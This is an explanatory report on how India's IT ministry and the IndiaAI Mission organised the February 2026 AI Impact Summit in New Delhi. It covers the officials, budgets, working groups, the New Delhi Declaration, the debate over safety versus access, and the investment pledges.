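# How India's IT Ministry and the IndiaAI Mission Led the 2026 AI Impact Summit

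## The ministry, the mission and the officials in charge

India hosted the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of government-led summits and the first held in the Global South. The United Kingdom started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in 2024, and France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair. Switzerland is to host the fifth in Geneva in 2027.

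The organisers arranged the agenda under three themes, which they called Sutras, from the Sanskrit word for thread: People, Planet and Progress. Seven working groups, called Chakras, or wheels, each took one subject. PIB's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a backgrounder from the government's press office, lists the subjects as human capital; inclusion for social empowerment; safe and trusted AI; science; resilience, innovation and efficiency; democratising AI resources; and AI for economic development and social good.

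The summit was planned for five days, but the government added a sixth because of public demand for the accompanying exhibition, which had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries. By the official count in Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), about 600,000 people attended in person, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations.

### A programme inside a ministry

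The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was responsible for all this. Its chain of command follows the normal Indian pattern. A Union minister sets policy and answers for it to Parliament, and a minister of state, a junior minister, shares the parliamentary work. The secretary, the ministry's senior civil servant, runs it from day to day, with additional secretaries and then joint secretaries below.

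The IndiaAI Mission, which organised the summit, is a spending programme within this structure. The cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved it on 7 March 2024 with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time). According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the announcement on the prime minister's website, the Mission is carried out by IndiaAI, an "Independent Business Division" of Digital India Corporation, which is a not-for-profit company under MeitY.

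The division is only partly "independent". It has its own chief executive, but the cabinet provides its money and mandate, and no act of Parliament gives it powers over anyone else. It can buy computing time, pay for research and convene meetings, but it cannot license or fine AI developers.

The Mission has seven components and a five-year budget. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, gave the breakdown to the upper house of Parliament in a written answer on 20 December 2024 (MeitY, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission*, 2024).

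| Component | Crore rupees | Share of total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | Access to specialised chips for start-ups and researchers |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | Indian-built foundation models |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | Funding for AI companies |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% | Fellowships, courses and data labs in smaller cities |
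| Application Development | 689.05 | 6.6% | AI tools for problems that government bodies put forward |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% | Shared non-personal data |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | Tools, checklists and governance frameworks |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% | Administration |

Access to computing power is by far the largest item in the budget, while the safety component gets about a fifth of what the government set aside for overheads. Part of the gap between computing and safety reflects cost, since a university project on bias needs far less money than a large data centre. But the proportions still show that the Mission's main purpose was to provide computing power before it was asked to run a summit in a series that had begun with safety.

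In December 2024 the IndiaAI Mission's compute component had bids from 19 companies and a target of 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, but no chips to offer. By February 2026, according to PIB, users could access more than 38,000 GPUs through a Mission portal for under 100 rupees an hour, compared with a global price that PIB put at over 200 rupees. Prasada told the lower house in August that the Mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, as ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

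Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams the Mission chose, released a language model and a speech generator in November. Both were trained from scratch in India, and the speech generator covers English and ten Indian languages. The team also built a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts. It can represent Indian text with as few as two-fifths of the tokens (the units a model reads) that OpenAI's GPT tokeniser uses, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

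The safety component has moved more slowly. It had eight research projects in December 2024 and 13 by the time of the summit. In October 2026 the Mission's chief operating officer still put the number at 13 and said more would follow once an AI Safety Institute was formally set up, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

### Who did what for the summit

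Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Union minister for electronics and IT, was the summit's political head. The Global Partnership on AI, which India then chaired, also listed him as minister of railways and of information and broadcasting (GPAI, 2024). His public role came mainly at the start and end of the summit. Before it opened, he chaired the press conference at which the ministry confirmed who was coming and what it expected to achieve, as recorded in *India AI Impact Summit Receives Phenomenal Global Response* by the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), another MeitY body. Modi inaugurated the summit on 19 February, and Vaishnaw presented the results to the press the next day.

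Prasada sat beside Vaishnaw at both press conferences. His written answers in Parliament are the best public record of how the Mission has spent its money.

S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, oversaw its preparations for the summit and did much of the work of explaining them. He joined the Indian Administrative Service, the career corps that fills most senior posts in state and central government, in 1989, and ran the industries department of the southern state of Tamil Nadu before coming to Delhi. *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, a conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, introduced him to an American audience as the secretary of a ministry taking a leading role in the event. In India, he chaired the detailed briefing on the summit's themes and working groups.

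On 18 February, a representative of Galgotias University presented a robot dog at the summit's exhibition as the university's own work, but social media users recognised it as the Unitree Go2, a Chinese product. Vaishnaw had earlier shared a clip of the robot online, which has since been deleted. Krishnan said the government did not want exhibitors to show things that were not theirs, and the organisers told the university to leave its stall.

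The chief executive of the Mission was Abhishek Singh, who joined the administrative service in 1995. He had previously run several of the government's digital bodies, including NeGD, the citizens' platform MyGov and Karmayogi Bharat, which trains civil servants online. Shortly before the summit, Voice&Data's *India AI Impact Summit powering inclusion at global scale* described him as central to India's AI strategy. At Krishnan's briefing he appeared as chief executive of IndiaAI, additional secretary of MeitY, the ministry that supervised the Mission, and director general of the National Informatics Centre, which builds and runs the government's computer systems.

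Kavita Bhatia was chief operating officer under Singh. Her summit work included speaking for the working groups. In an interview with Dua and Kumar for the trade publisher Elets, she discussed one group's conclusions and the proposed AI Commons, a collection of proven AI applications for others to reuse and adapt.

The directors came next, at the level where a secretariat would normally sit. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on 'Democratizing AI'* lists two of them at Krishnan's briefing, the director Mohammed Y. Safirulla K. and the joint director Shikha Dahiya, and gives their posts in the Mission but no separate summit titles. Safirulla had already represented the Mission by video at a closed-door dialogue held by the think tank Carnegie India in 2025. The heads of the India Semiconductor Mission, Digital India Corporation and CERT-In, the agency that responds to cyberattacks,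 also attended the briefing. By then, the summit had evidently become work for the whole ministry.

### Help from outside the ministry

More than 20 heads of state and some 60 ministers came to New Delhi. MeitY has no embassies, so the Ministry of External Affairs used its own to support the summit. Indian ambassadors and consuls general wrote articles for publications around the world in the weeks before it, according to the ministry's spokesperson, Randhir Jaiswal, quoted in Lokmat Times's *AI Impact Summit 2026 to spotlight inclusive and responsible AI governance* (2026). Jaiswal also joined the closing press conference. Digital Watch's session summary, *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), says the external affairs ministry had a role in organising the event and that Jaiswal described the two ministries' joint work as that of "Team India".

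MeitY still kept the lead. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw presented the outcomes, with Prasada and Krishnan on the platform and the external affairs ministry represented by its spokesperson.

The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Sood, attended Vaishnaw's press conference before the summit. His office's contribution is easiest to trace in its publications. It published a white paper on democratising access, dated December 2025, which PIB used as a reference for its account of the seven working groups. It also devoted an issue of its magazine, *Vigyan Dhara*, to AI, with a chapter on the summit, another on the office's own part in Indian AI, and an interview with the Mission's chief executive. The office provided intellectual support on the summit's central theme, a much smaller job than running the summit.

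### The change of leadership

Singh left less than six weeks after the summit closed. On 31 March 2026 the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which decides senior postings, made him director general of the National Testing Agency, which runs India's large entrance examinations. The same reshuffle gave the information and broadcasting ministry a new secretary. The government had cleared Singh for secretary-rank posts in February, so his transfer looks more like ordinary rotation than a response to the summit. He was still at the agency in September, when he spoke of exporting India's examination system as a "digital public good", as Hindustan Times reported in *NTA aims to export Indian exam system as global ‘digital public good’* (2026).

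The committee named no successor at the Mission, and the post was vacant for nine weeks. On 2 June, IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported the appointment of Saurabh Vijay, chief executive of the Unique Identification Authority of India, which issues the national identity number, Aadhaar. "Additional charge" is the civil service's term for a second post held alongside an official's main one. The National Informatics Centre, which Singh had also headed, had by then passed to Priyank Bharti, who became chair of the Online Gaming Authority at the same time.

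Vijay, who trained as a civil engineer, joined the administrative service in 1998. He was in charge of expenditure in Maharashtra's finance department before moving to the identity authority. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that the Mission announced his arrival on 5 June and that of Sudeep Shrivastava, who replaced Bhatia as chief operating officer. Shrivastava remained a joint secretary of MeitY.

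So the Mission again had a chief executive who also ran another large organisation. Singh had done the same, but he was also an additional secretary in the ministry, whereas Vijay's main post is at a separate statutory authority. Of the two new leaders, only Shrivastava is based in MeitY. He had attended Krishnan's briefing before the summit, so he was familiar with what the organisers had promised. He was still in both posts in October.

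The ministry's own leadership did not change. Prasada answered for the Mission in Parliament in August. Krishnan spoke as secretary on 4 December at a conference for entrepreneurs, which IANS covered in *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026). Vaishnaw was still the minister on 6 December, when Hindustan Times published *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

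Vaishnaw's role now extends beyond MeitY. He chairs the AI Governance and Economic Group, in which secretaries from six departments are to coordinate AI policy, assess AI's effect on jobs and draw up a ten-year deployment plan, according to Tech Observer's *Centre forms AI governance body to assess job impact, frame policy*. The group will sort uses of AI into those to deploy, pilot or defer.

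## How the seven working groups were run and what they produced

MeitY opened a public consultation on the summit in June 2025, eight months before the event. It then settled on seven themes and set up a working group for each. By PIB's count, more than 100 countries took part. India chaired each group alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*.

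It is unclear how much the consultation shaped the themes. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the Mission's list of documents from the summit, includes no summary of the responses. In *Reflections and Recommendations*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, asks future hosts to publish the written submissions they receive and explain how these affected the outcome.

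### Chairs, meetings and drafts

Only one working group has a clear record of who chose its chair, and it was the ministry. IIT Madras, an engineering university, reported that its director, V. Kamakoti, thanked MeitY at a meeting in Chennai in December 2025 for appointing a colleague, Balaraman Ravindran, to lead the group on safe and trusted AI, and for choosing the university as the venue.

The Press Information Bureau (2025) announced a full-day conference in Chennai on 11 December, with a closed working group meeting that members could also join online. More meetings followed in Mumbai on 8 January, Chennai on the 10th, Hyderabad on the 16th and Bengaluru on the 20th. NeGD's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Mumbai* (2026) and Digital India's matching notices for Chennai, Hyderabad and Bengaluru give the city in their titles but not the working group.

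The group on economic growth met in Lucknow the same month. The organisers wanted countries to contribute to the group's products and also to present Indian uses of AI as examples for others to scale up, according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Convenes Hybrid Working Group Meeting on AI for Economic Growth* (2026). Abhishek Singh gave the keynote. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Harry Verweij, a Dutch ambassador-at-large, spoke in the co-chairs' session.

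Ravindran gave the fullest account of how a group drafted its work, in an interview with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India for *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026). Ravindran and the co-chairs decided what their group would produce and wrote a base document, which the members discussed over several rounds. The Mission coordinated all the groups' official products.

The ministry kept control of the themes, the appointments and the Declaration but, at least in Ravindran's group, left the content of the products to the chairs. This carried little risk because Ravindran had already led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, and the group's base document borrowed principles from them.

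### The seven products

The summit's third day, 18 February, opened with the groups' results, according to Digital India's *India's vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), dated 19 February, mentions at least one product from each group. Neither the Declaration nor PIB's guide to the groups names the chairs, so the table gives only the names that appear in accounts of individual groups. Ghosh's place in the table is inferred from the Lucknow programme.

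| Group | Remit | Indian chair | Co-chairs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Training workers and easing changes of job | Not named | Not named | Guiding principles for reskilling; playbook on workforce development |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | AI that serves and represents diverse communities | Not named | Not named | Platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Safe and trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards | Balaraman Ravindran | Brazil, Japan | Trusted AI Commons; guidance note on AI governance |
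| Science | AI in research, and collaboration between countries | Not named | Not named | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy and fewer resources | Not named | Not named | Guiding principles; playbook on AI infrastructure |
| Democratising AI resources | Fairer access to compute, data and other basic resources | Not named | Not named | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
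| Economic growth and social good | Spreading uses of AI that raise productivity and welfare | Debjani Ghosh (probable) | Netherlands, others | Global AI Impact Commons |

The Mission's list differs slightly from the Declaration. It includes an "Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI", presumably the inclusion group's platform under another name, and papers on child safety, climate and human flourishing that the Declaration does not mention. It omits the Global AI Impact Commons and both playbooks.

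Two groups also have different names in the Declaration. "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment", and "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI". The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the Declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats "secure and trusted AI" as the end point of a shift away from the existential risks discussed at Bletchley.

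### The Safe and Trusted AI group

Ravindran heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras. The group's co-chairs were Yoichi Iida for Japan and Ambassador Garcia for Brazil. PIB describes the group's task as strengthening countries' capacity to govern AI and helping them learn from each other.

The group was working on both of its eventual products in December. *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, a programme from Ravindran's research centre, CeRAI, lists one closed roundtable on governance guidelines at the Chennai meeting and another on an "AI Safety Commons". The Commons was to hold datasets, benchmarks, tools, best practices and governance protocols. By February it had become the Trusted AI Commons.

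Ravindran says the three chairs never disagreed about the substance of the products, only about mechanisms and wording. Brazil and Japan shared India's view that regulation should not hold back AI adoption. That made the work go smoothly, but it also meant the chairs did not have to settle the main dispute in AI governance, which is how far governments should restrict developers.

Only countries and international organisations were members of the group, but Ravindran says that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea of the Commons when the group raised it.

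The guidance note on AI governance is the more modest of the two products. It lists the issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. Some issues concern regulation, and others concern what Ravindran calls enablement, such as providing computing power and training people. Twenty-two countries endorsed the note, about a quarter of the number that endorsed the Declaration. Ravindran thinks almost none of the 22 would have supported a prescriptive text.

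The Trusted AI Commons is meant to be an online repository of tools for testing whether AI systems are safe and reliable. It is open to everyone, but the group designed it for countries with few resources, where developers often lack suitable benchmarks and data. A government could take a bias test or an auditing tool from it and use it under its own rules. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, from an Indian think tank, the Centre for Public Policy Research, describes the planned organisation:

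- India hosts a small secretariat.
- An informal steering group meets twice a year.
- Volunteers contribute the material.

CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the Commons, while Carnegie India gives the figure of 22 for the guidance note. The same countries may have endorsed both.

Work on the Commons continued after the summit. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps its own catalogue of AI testing tools, launched a call for open-source tools at a summit session on 17 February. Its partners in the call included the UK AI Security Institute, Mozilla and the French developer Mistral AI. Submissions were due by 31 March and were to feed into the "forthcoming" Commons.

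In June the Commons had still not launched. Ravindran said the team had begun gathering resources and that an announcement would come soon. The OECD had agreed to feature the material in its repositories. But the group had not received enough money for development work, so for the time being the Commons could only collect and publicise what others had built. The group's chair was cautious about who would maintain it, saying that "as I understand it" India would be the host. Ravindran did not name an institution.

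The group's work also led research institutes and civil society organisations, mainly in developing countries, to form the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI, which they launched at the summit. The Mission approves of the network, but no government backs it.

### The Global AI Impact Commons

The economic growth group produced the other Commons, which collects examples of AI in use rather than tools for testing it. An education ministry, for instance, could search it for systems that have helped schools elsewhere. By June the Commons had several case studies, according to Ravindran, and its team was working with philanthropic funders.

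Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, is sceptical of such projects. In *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us About Its Tech Diplomacy* (2026), he points out that India has proposed similar collections before. During its G20 presidency it launched a repository of digital public infrastructure, which MeitY maintains, and at the United Nations it has promoted a portal for cooperation on cybersecurity. Basu argues that these projects let India present itself as a leader of the Global South without taking a position that might upset the United States, China or anyone else.

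Basu accepts that repositories can be useful to developing countries, since they are voluntary and come without conditions. But a list of good examples does not provide the money or technology needed to copy them. The list can also mislead if governments submit only their successes, so Basu wants each entry to include problems and criticisms. This seems the right test for the Global AI Impact Commons, because a health ministry deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool needs to know where it failed.

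### Negotiating the Declaration

Secretary Krishnan gave the main official account of the negotiations in NDTV's *We Democratised AI*. Krishnan said that democratising AI had been a major aim of the talks and that India had achieved it, but did not say which countries had asked for changes or what India had given up.

On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, officials circulated a revised draft of the declaration among EU member states (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). It differs from the final text only in grammar, spelling and the list of endorsers, which was still to be completed. Since the draft was already a revision, any dispute over its content took place earlier, and at the summit India was collecting endorsements for a finished text.

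The Declaration commits its endorsers to very little. They "take note of" the Charter, the Global AI Impact Commons, the science network and most of the other products, and "recognize" the development of the Trusted AI Commons. It describes at least one product of every group as voluntary, and provides for no funding, deadlines, reporting duties or follow-up body. The nearest thing to a promise is that endorsers "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

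Krishnan told NDTV that India expected the signatories to follow the guidelines they had agreed on. This is only a political hope, because the Declaration does not oblige them to adopt any guidelines.

The number of endorsers rose quickly. At a press conference on 20 February, transcribed by Digital Watch, Vaishnaw put it at 70 countries, compared with about 60 at the Paris summit. The next day he announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, when the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 91. The external affairs ministry's final list has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some headlines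 counted the organisations as countries.

The list is politically broad, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel and all 27 EU members. The United States and the United Kingdom had both refused to sign at Paris, so their support was a bigger gain for India than the rise in the number of countries. But the list has less support from parts of the Global South, which the organisers said they were speaking for. It includes only 12 of Africa's 54 countries, and omits South Africa and Nigeria.

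### Did voluntary wording buy the signatures?

Several critics think India won wide support by asking for almost nothing. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises Marília Maciel's argument that the cautious phrasing is a retreat from even modest ambition. Maciel adds that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary schemes rather than firm political commitments. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) finds no concrete commitments on open-source AI, although the Declaration praises it.

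Complaints also came from Brazil, which had co-chaired the safety group. Dias (2026) reports in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva came to New Delhi to argue for governing AI through multilateral institutions. The Declaration mentions neither the United Nations nor multilateralism. According to a report that Dias cites, Lula signed it reluctantly.

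The American position strengthens the critics' case. The US delegation warned at the summit against centralised global control of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a sign that the United States may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. The United States would almost certainly not have endorsed a binding text.

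The content of the Delhi text must have mattered as well as its voluntary wording, because the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, which was also non-binding. Leaving out the United Nations probably made it easier for the United States to sign the Delhi text.

Vaishnaw and Krishnan treated the number of signatures as proof of success. Ravindran makes a better defence, arguing that countries differ too much for a prescriptive global text to work, and that the New Delhi summit produced things people could use as well as a declaration. The critics are right that the Declaration creates no obligations, so Ravindran's defence depends on whether those products are any good. In June, one of the two main repositories had no launch date and too little money. Ravindran wants the Geneva summit to produce more actionable results and firmer commitments of resources.

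Some of the follow-up may move to the United Nations. In May the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, published *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), which proposed linking the summit's results to the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ravindran now sits on the scientific panel.

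## What the summit was for: wider access or control of AI's dangers

People disagreed about the summit's results partly because they disagreed about its purpose. The officials wanted to spread AI to countries that lack it. Many people who had followed the summit series since Bletchley Park wanted governments to deal with the dangers of frontier models, the most capable systems then available. Civil society groups objected that they had no platform while company heads did.

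### The officials' case

At the briefing in New Delhi before the summit, Krishnan said that governments around the world worried that AI would remain in a few places, controlled by a few companies. He proposed giving every country access to compute, models and data, so that people could build AI suited to their own societies and use it in health care, farming, education and government.

Krishnan had given a longer version at CSIS in December 2025. He argued that AI is the one chance many developing countries have to "leapfrog", or skip stages of development, as some did by adopting mobile phones without first building landline networks. A country with too few doctors could give the ones it has better diagnostic tools. Small loans are now expensive to assess, but lenders could use a street vendor's record of mobile payments to decide whether to make one.

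Krishnan also offered India's way of paying for compute as an example to others. The Mission had considered covering part of the cost of building computing capacity. It decided instead to let private companies supply the chips at an agreed price, and to subsidise the start-ups, researchers and students who use them. The Mission's 38,000 GPUs suggest that this works in India, but it is less useful to a poor country without companies willing to install chips or a government able to pay.

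Krishnan said openly that the organisers had put access first and "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" towards what AI could do for human development. He thought this suited the mood in India, where white-collar jobs, which AI threatens most, make up a smaller share of work than in rich countries. His interviewer cited a Pew survey in which 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans.

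Singh and Vaishnaw supported the same programme but stressed other parts of it. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before the event, Singh put wider access to compute, data and algorithms last of three goals, after using AI to empower people and promote innovation, and "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". Singh also wanted AI companies to share data on how people use their products, so that governments could plan retraining.

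Vaishnaw talked most about India's standing. At his press conference on 20 February, transcribed by Digital Watch, he presented the investment pledges as a sign that "the world has confidence on India's role in the new AI age". When a reporter asked how long AI would take to reach the last person in India, Vaishnaw promised hard work but gave no date.

Singh's hope of making India the world's AI supplier partly conflicts with Krishnan's worry about concentration. A country that can buy AI services from India as well as from the United States has more choice, but it still depends on a foreign supplier.

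### Whether New Delhi displaced safety

The case against the broad agenda starts from the fact that only the United States and China can build frontier models. The first two summits brought together a fairly small group of governments and companies. Transformer credits the Bletchley summit with a declaration that acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and the Seoul summit with commitments from developers to safety testing. The UN and other bodies already work on access and development. On this view, a summit that takes on every AI issue gives up the work on AI's dangers that it was best placed to do.

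Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises talks on international AI governance, told Transformer he was worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would tell organisers with seven themes to push one or two. Lucia Velasco of Oxford University doubted that an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries far behind it in AI. She and her co-authors had proposed that leading AI countries and companies handle the safety of advanced AI while a broader group considers its public benefits. That split would have let India hold the summit it wanted without displacing talks on severe risks.

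The companies' pledges support the critics, since neither concerns dangerous capabilities. In the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultures, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks ranging from child safety to loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful and called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

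Vaishnaw said the pledges were the first time all the big AI companies had come on the same stage and agreed. But developers had already made commitments at the Seoul summit, and Ravindran says two companies declined to sign in New Delhi.

Singh replied to the safety critics that the risks of frontier models "remain on the table" but that the conversation had "moved on from Bletchley Park". He said that over the last two years "the worst has not come true". This is a weak argument, because two years without a disaster are little evidence about the risks of more capable models. Shortly before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest systems.

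By June, Nidhi Singh and Ravindran were discussing models that could find and exploit software flaws on their own. Ravindran said people had not expected this, and that India had to rely on other countries' models to find such flaws in its own software because Indian developers had focused on other uses. He still did not expect a catastrophe, since defenders can use the same models to fix their systems.

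Ravindran makes a better defence of the agenda than Singh. He argues that in countries where AI could improve basic health care and schooling, it would be wrong to open the conversation with a remote existential risk. He also thinks job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots belong in the safety debate. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance, and Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa told Transformer that earlier work on AI safety had not done enough to include the developing world. But Ravindran's argument depends on existential risk being remote, which many safety researchers dispute.

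Ravindran also says that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with safety and related subjects. The related subjects include access and cross-border collaboration, so the figure does not show how much of the programme was about safety.

At Vaishnaw's press conference, a reporter from The Hindu asked him whether the government expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) within two years, and whether India was prepared. The Digital Watch transcript records no answer.

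The critics are right that the New Delhi summit produced no commitment aimed at severe risks from frontier models. But a narrower summit might not have produced one either. The United States opposes global governance of AI, and might well have withheld its support from a meeting devoted to severe risks.

### Who had a platform

Other critics were more concerned with who got to speak than with frontier models. Gupta, the founding director of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the summit's 793 public events in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), written for the website Tech Policy Press. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the events, and multinational companies and industry associations helped organise another 35%. Company heads had a CEO roundtable and a prominent place in the leaders' plenary, while labour leaders, human rights defenders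 and marginalised communities had no equivalent.

Gupta argues that this structure gives corporations "parity with sovereign governments" and makes it seem normal for AI companies to negotiate any rules directly with states while the people who bear the consequences are absent.

Events on 19 February supported the complaint. Civil society groups could not attend that day, when Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives, according to Tech Policy Press. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, objected to this on a panel that the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a far-off room. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) adds that the panel was the summit's only all-women one. Nelson also pointed out that the summit clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

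Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) took the criticism further. Amnesty's research director, Erika Guevara Rosas, said that the summit's rhetoric contrasted with harmful uses of AI in India, and that the technology was strengthening state and corporate control there.

Officials answered that they had let the public in. According to Brookings, Krishnan called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Bletchley had about 100 participants and Paris just over 1,000, all invited by the organisers. Earlier summits had closed days too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the summits have consistently set aside their second day for private talks between governments and companies, with very few civil society groups present.

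Openness had benefits. In Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, Melamed of the UN Foundation described "amazing conversations" in the corridors with young Indians using AI to build businesses and social projects. But attending the exhibition gave nobody influence over the official texts. Gupta's charge best fits the leaders' day and the voluntary pledges. It fits Ravindran's working group less well, because companies were not members of that group either.

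### Was it a trade fair?

Some policymakers told Nolan that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering, and Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* called it "an all-purpose trade show". Promoting India's AI industry was one of Singh's stated goals, so the description is partly accurate, and the summit's success as a trade fair depends on the investment it attracts.

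The official investment totals changed several times. On 17 February, PIB reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in Indian AI over the next two years. Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers* says this forecast covered everything from infrastructure to applications. Three days later he announced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, which Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026) says included power and digital connectivity as well as data centres. Venture capital firms had promised about $20 billion more for start-ups developing advanced technology.

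The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026) reported that an official statement on 2 March went back to "over $200 billion". The same day, Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) put the total at $240 billion. According to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Prasada later told Parliament that commitments exceeded $250 billion, but his figure included models, hardware and applications. Vaishnaw had used the same number for infrastructure only.

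Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, account for 84% of the $250 billion. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. If they spread their spending evenly, they would invest only about $50 billion in the first two years, and other companies would have to invest another $150 billion to meet Vaishnaw's two-year forecast.

Before the summit, Vaishnaw said in a video from the Central Bureau of Communication that about $70 billion was already going into infrastructure. The later investment totals may include this money.

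There appears to be no public tally of what companies have spent since February. Prokerala's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) reported in July on commitments by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but these are also promises. Amazon pledged $48 billion, more than half of the nearly $80 billion, but has earmarked only a little over $21 billion of its pledge for AI and cloud computing. Microsoft pledged its $17.5 billion in 2025.

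Past investment was far smaller than the pledges. Vismay Basu's *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (2026) put private investment in Indian AI at $4.1 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion the year before. In October, Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) gave a larger figure that still left India far behind. Such figures may omit much of the spending on data centres, so they do not prove the pledges false, but they show how steeply investment would have to rise to meet them.

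The government had spent 65 crore rupees (about $7 million) on the summit by 9 March, more than three times the Mission's five-year budget for safe and trusted AI. Prasada said the summit was not designed to estimate growth or jobs.

Vaishnaw also reported more than 500,000 visitors, a figure The Tribune says referred to the exhibition. The exhibition had then been open to the public for four days, which would mean an average of more than 125,000 visitors a day. On the second day he had put attendance at just over 70,000, according to Business Today's *'If anybody has faced any problems...'* (2026). Either the later crowds were much larger, or the total includes repeat visits. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, which is about the number who had registered by 18 February, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21* (2026).

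### Crowds, closures and the robot dog

Attendees had trouble getting in and out of the venue. Krishnan had told his CSIS audience that it was large and that delegates would not need to move around much outside it. The Star's *India's AI Summit opening in New Delhi marred by long queues, confusion* (2026) describes overcrowding on the first day. According to Nolan's *Inside India’s AI Impact Summit* (2026), exhibitors had to leave without warning around noon because Modi was visiting, and the gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m. The start-up NeoSapien lost its display devices during the closure, though police later recovered them.

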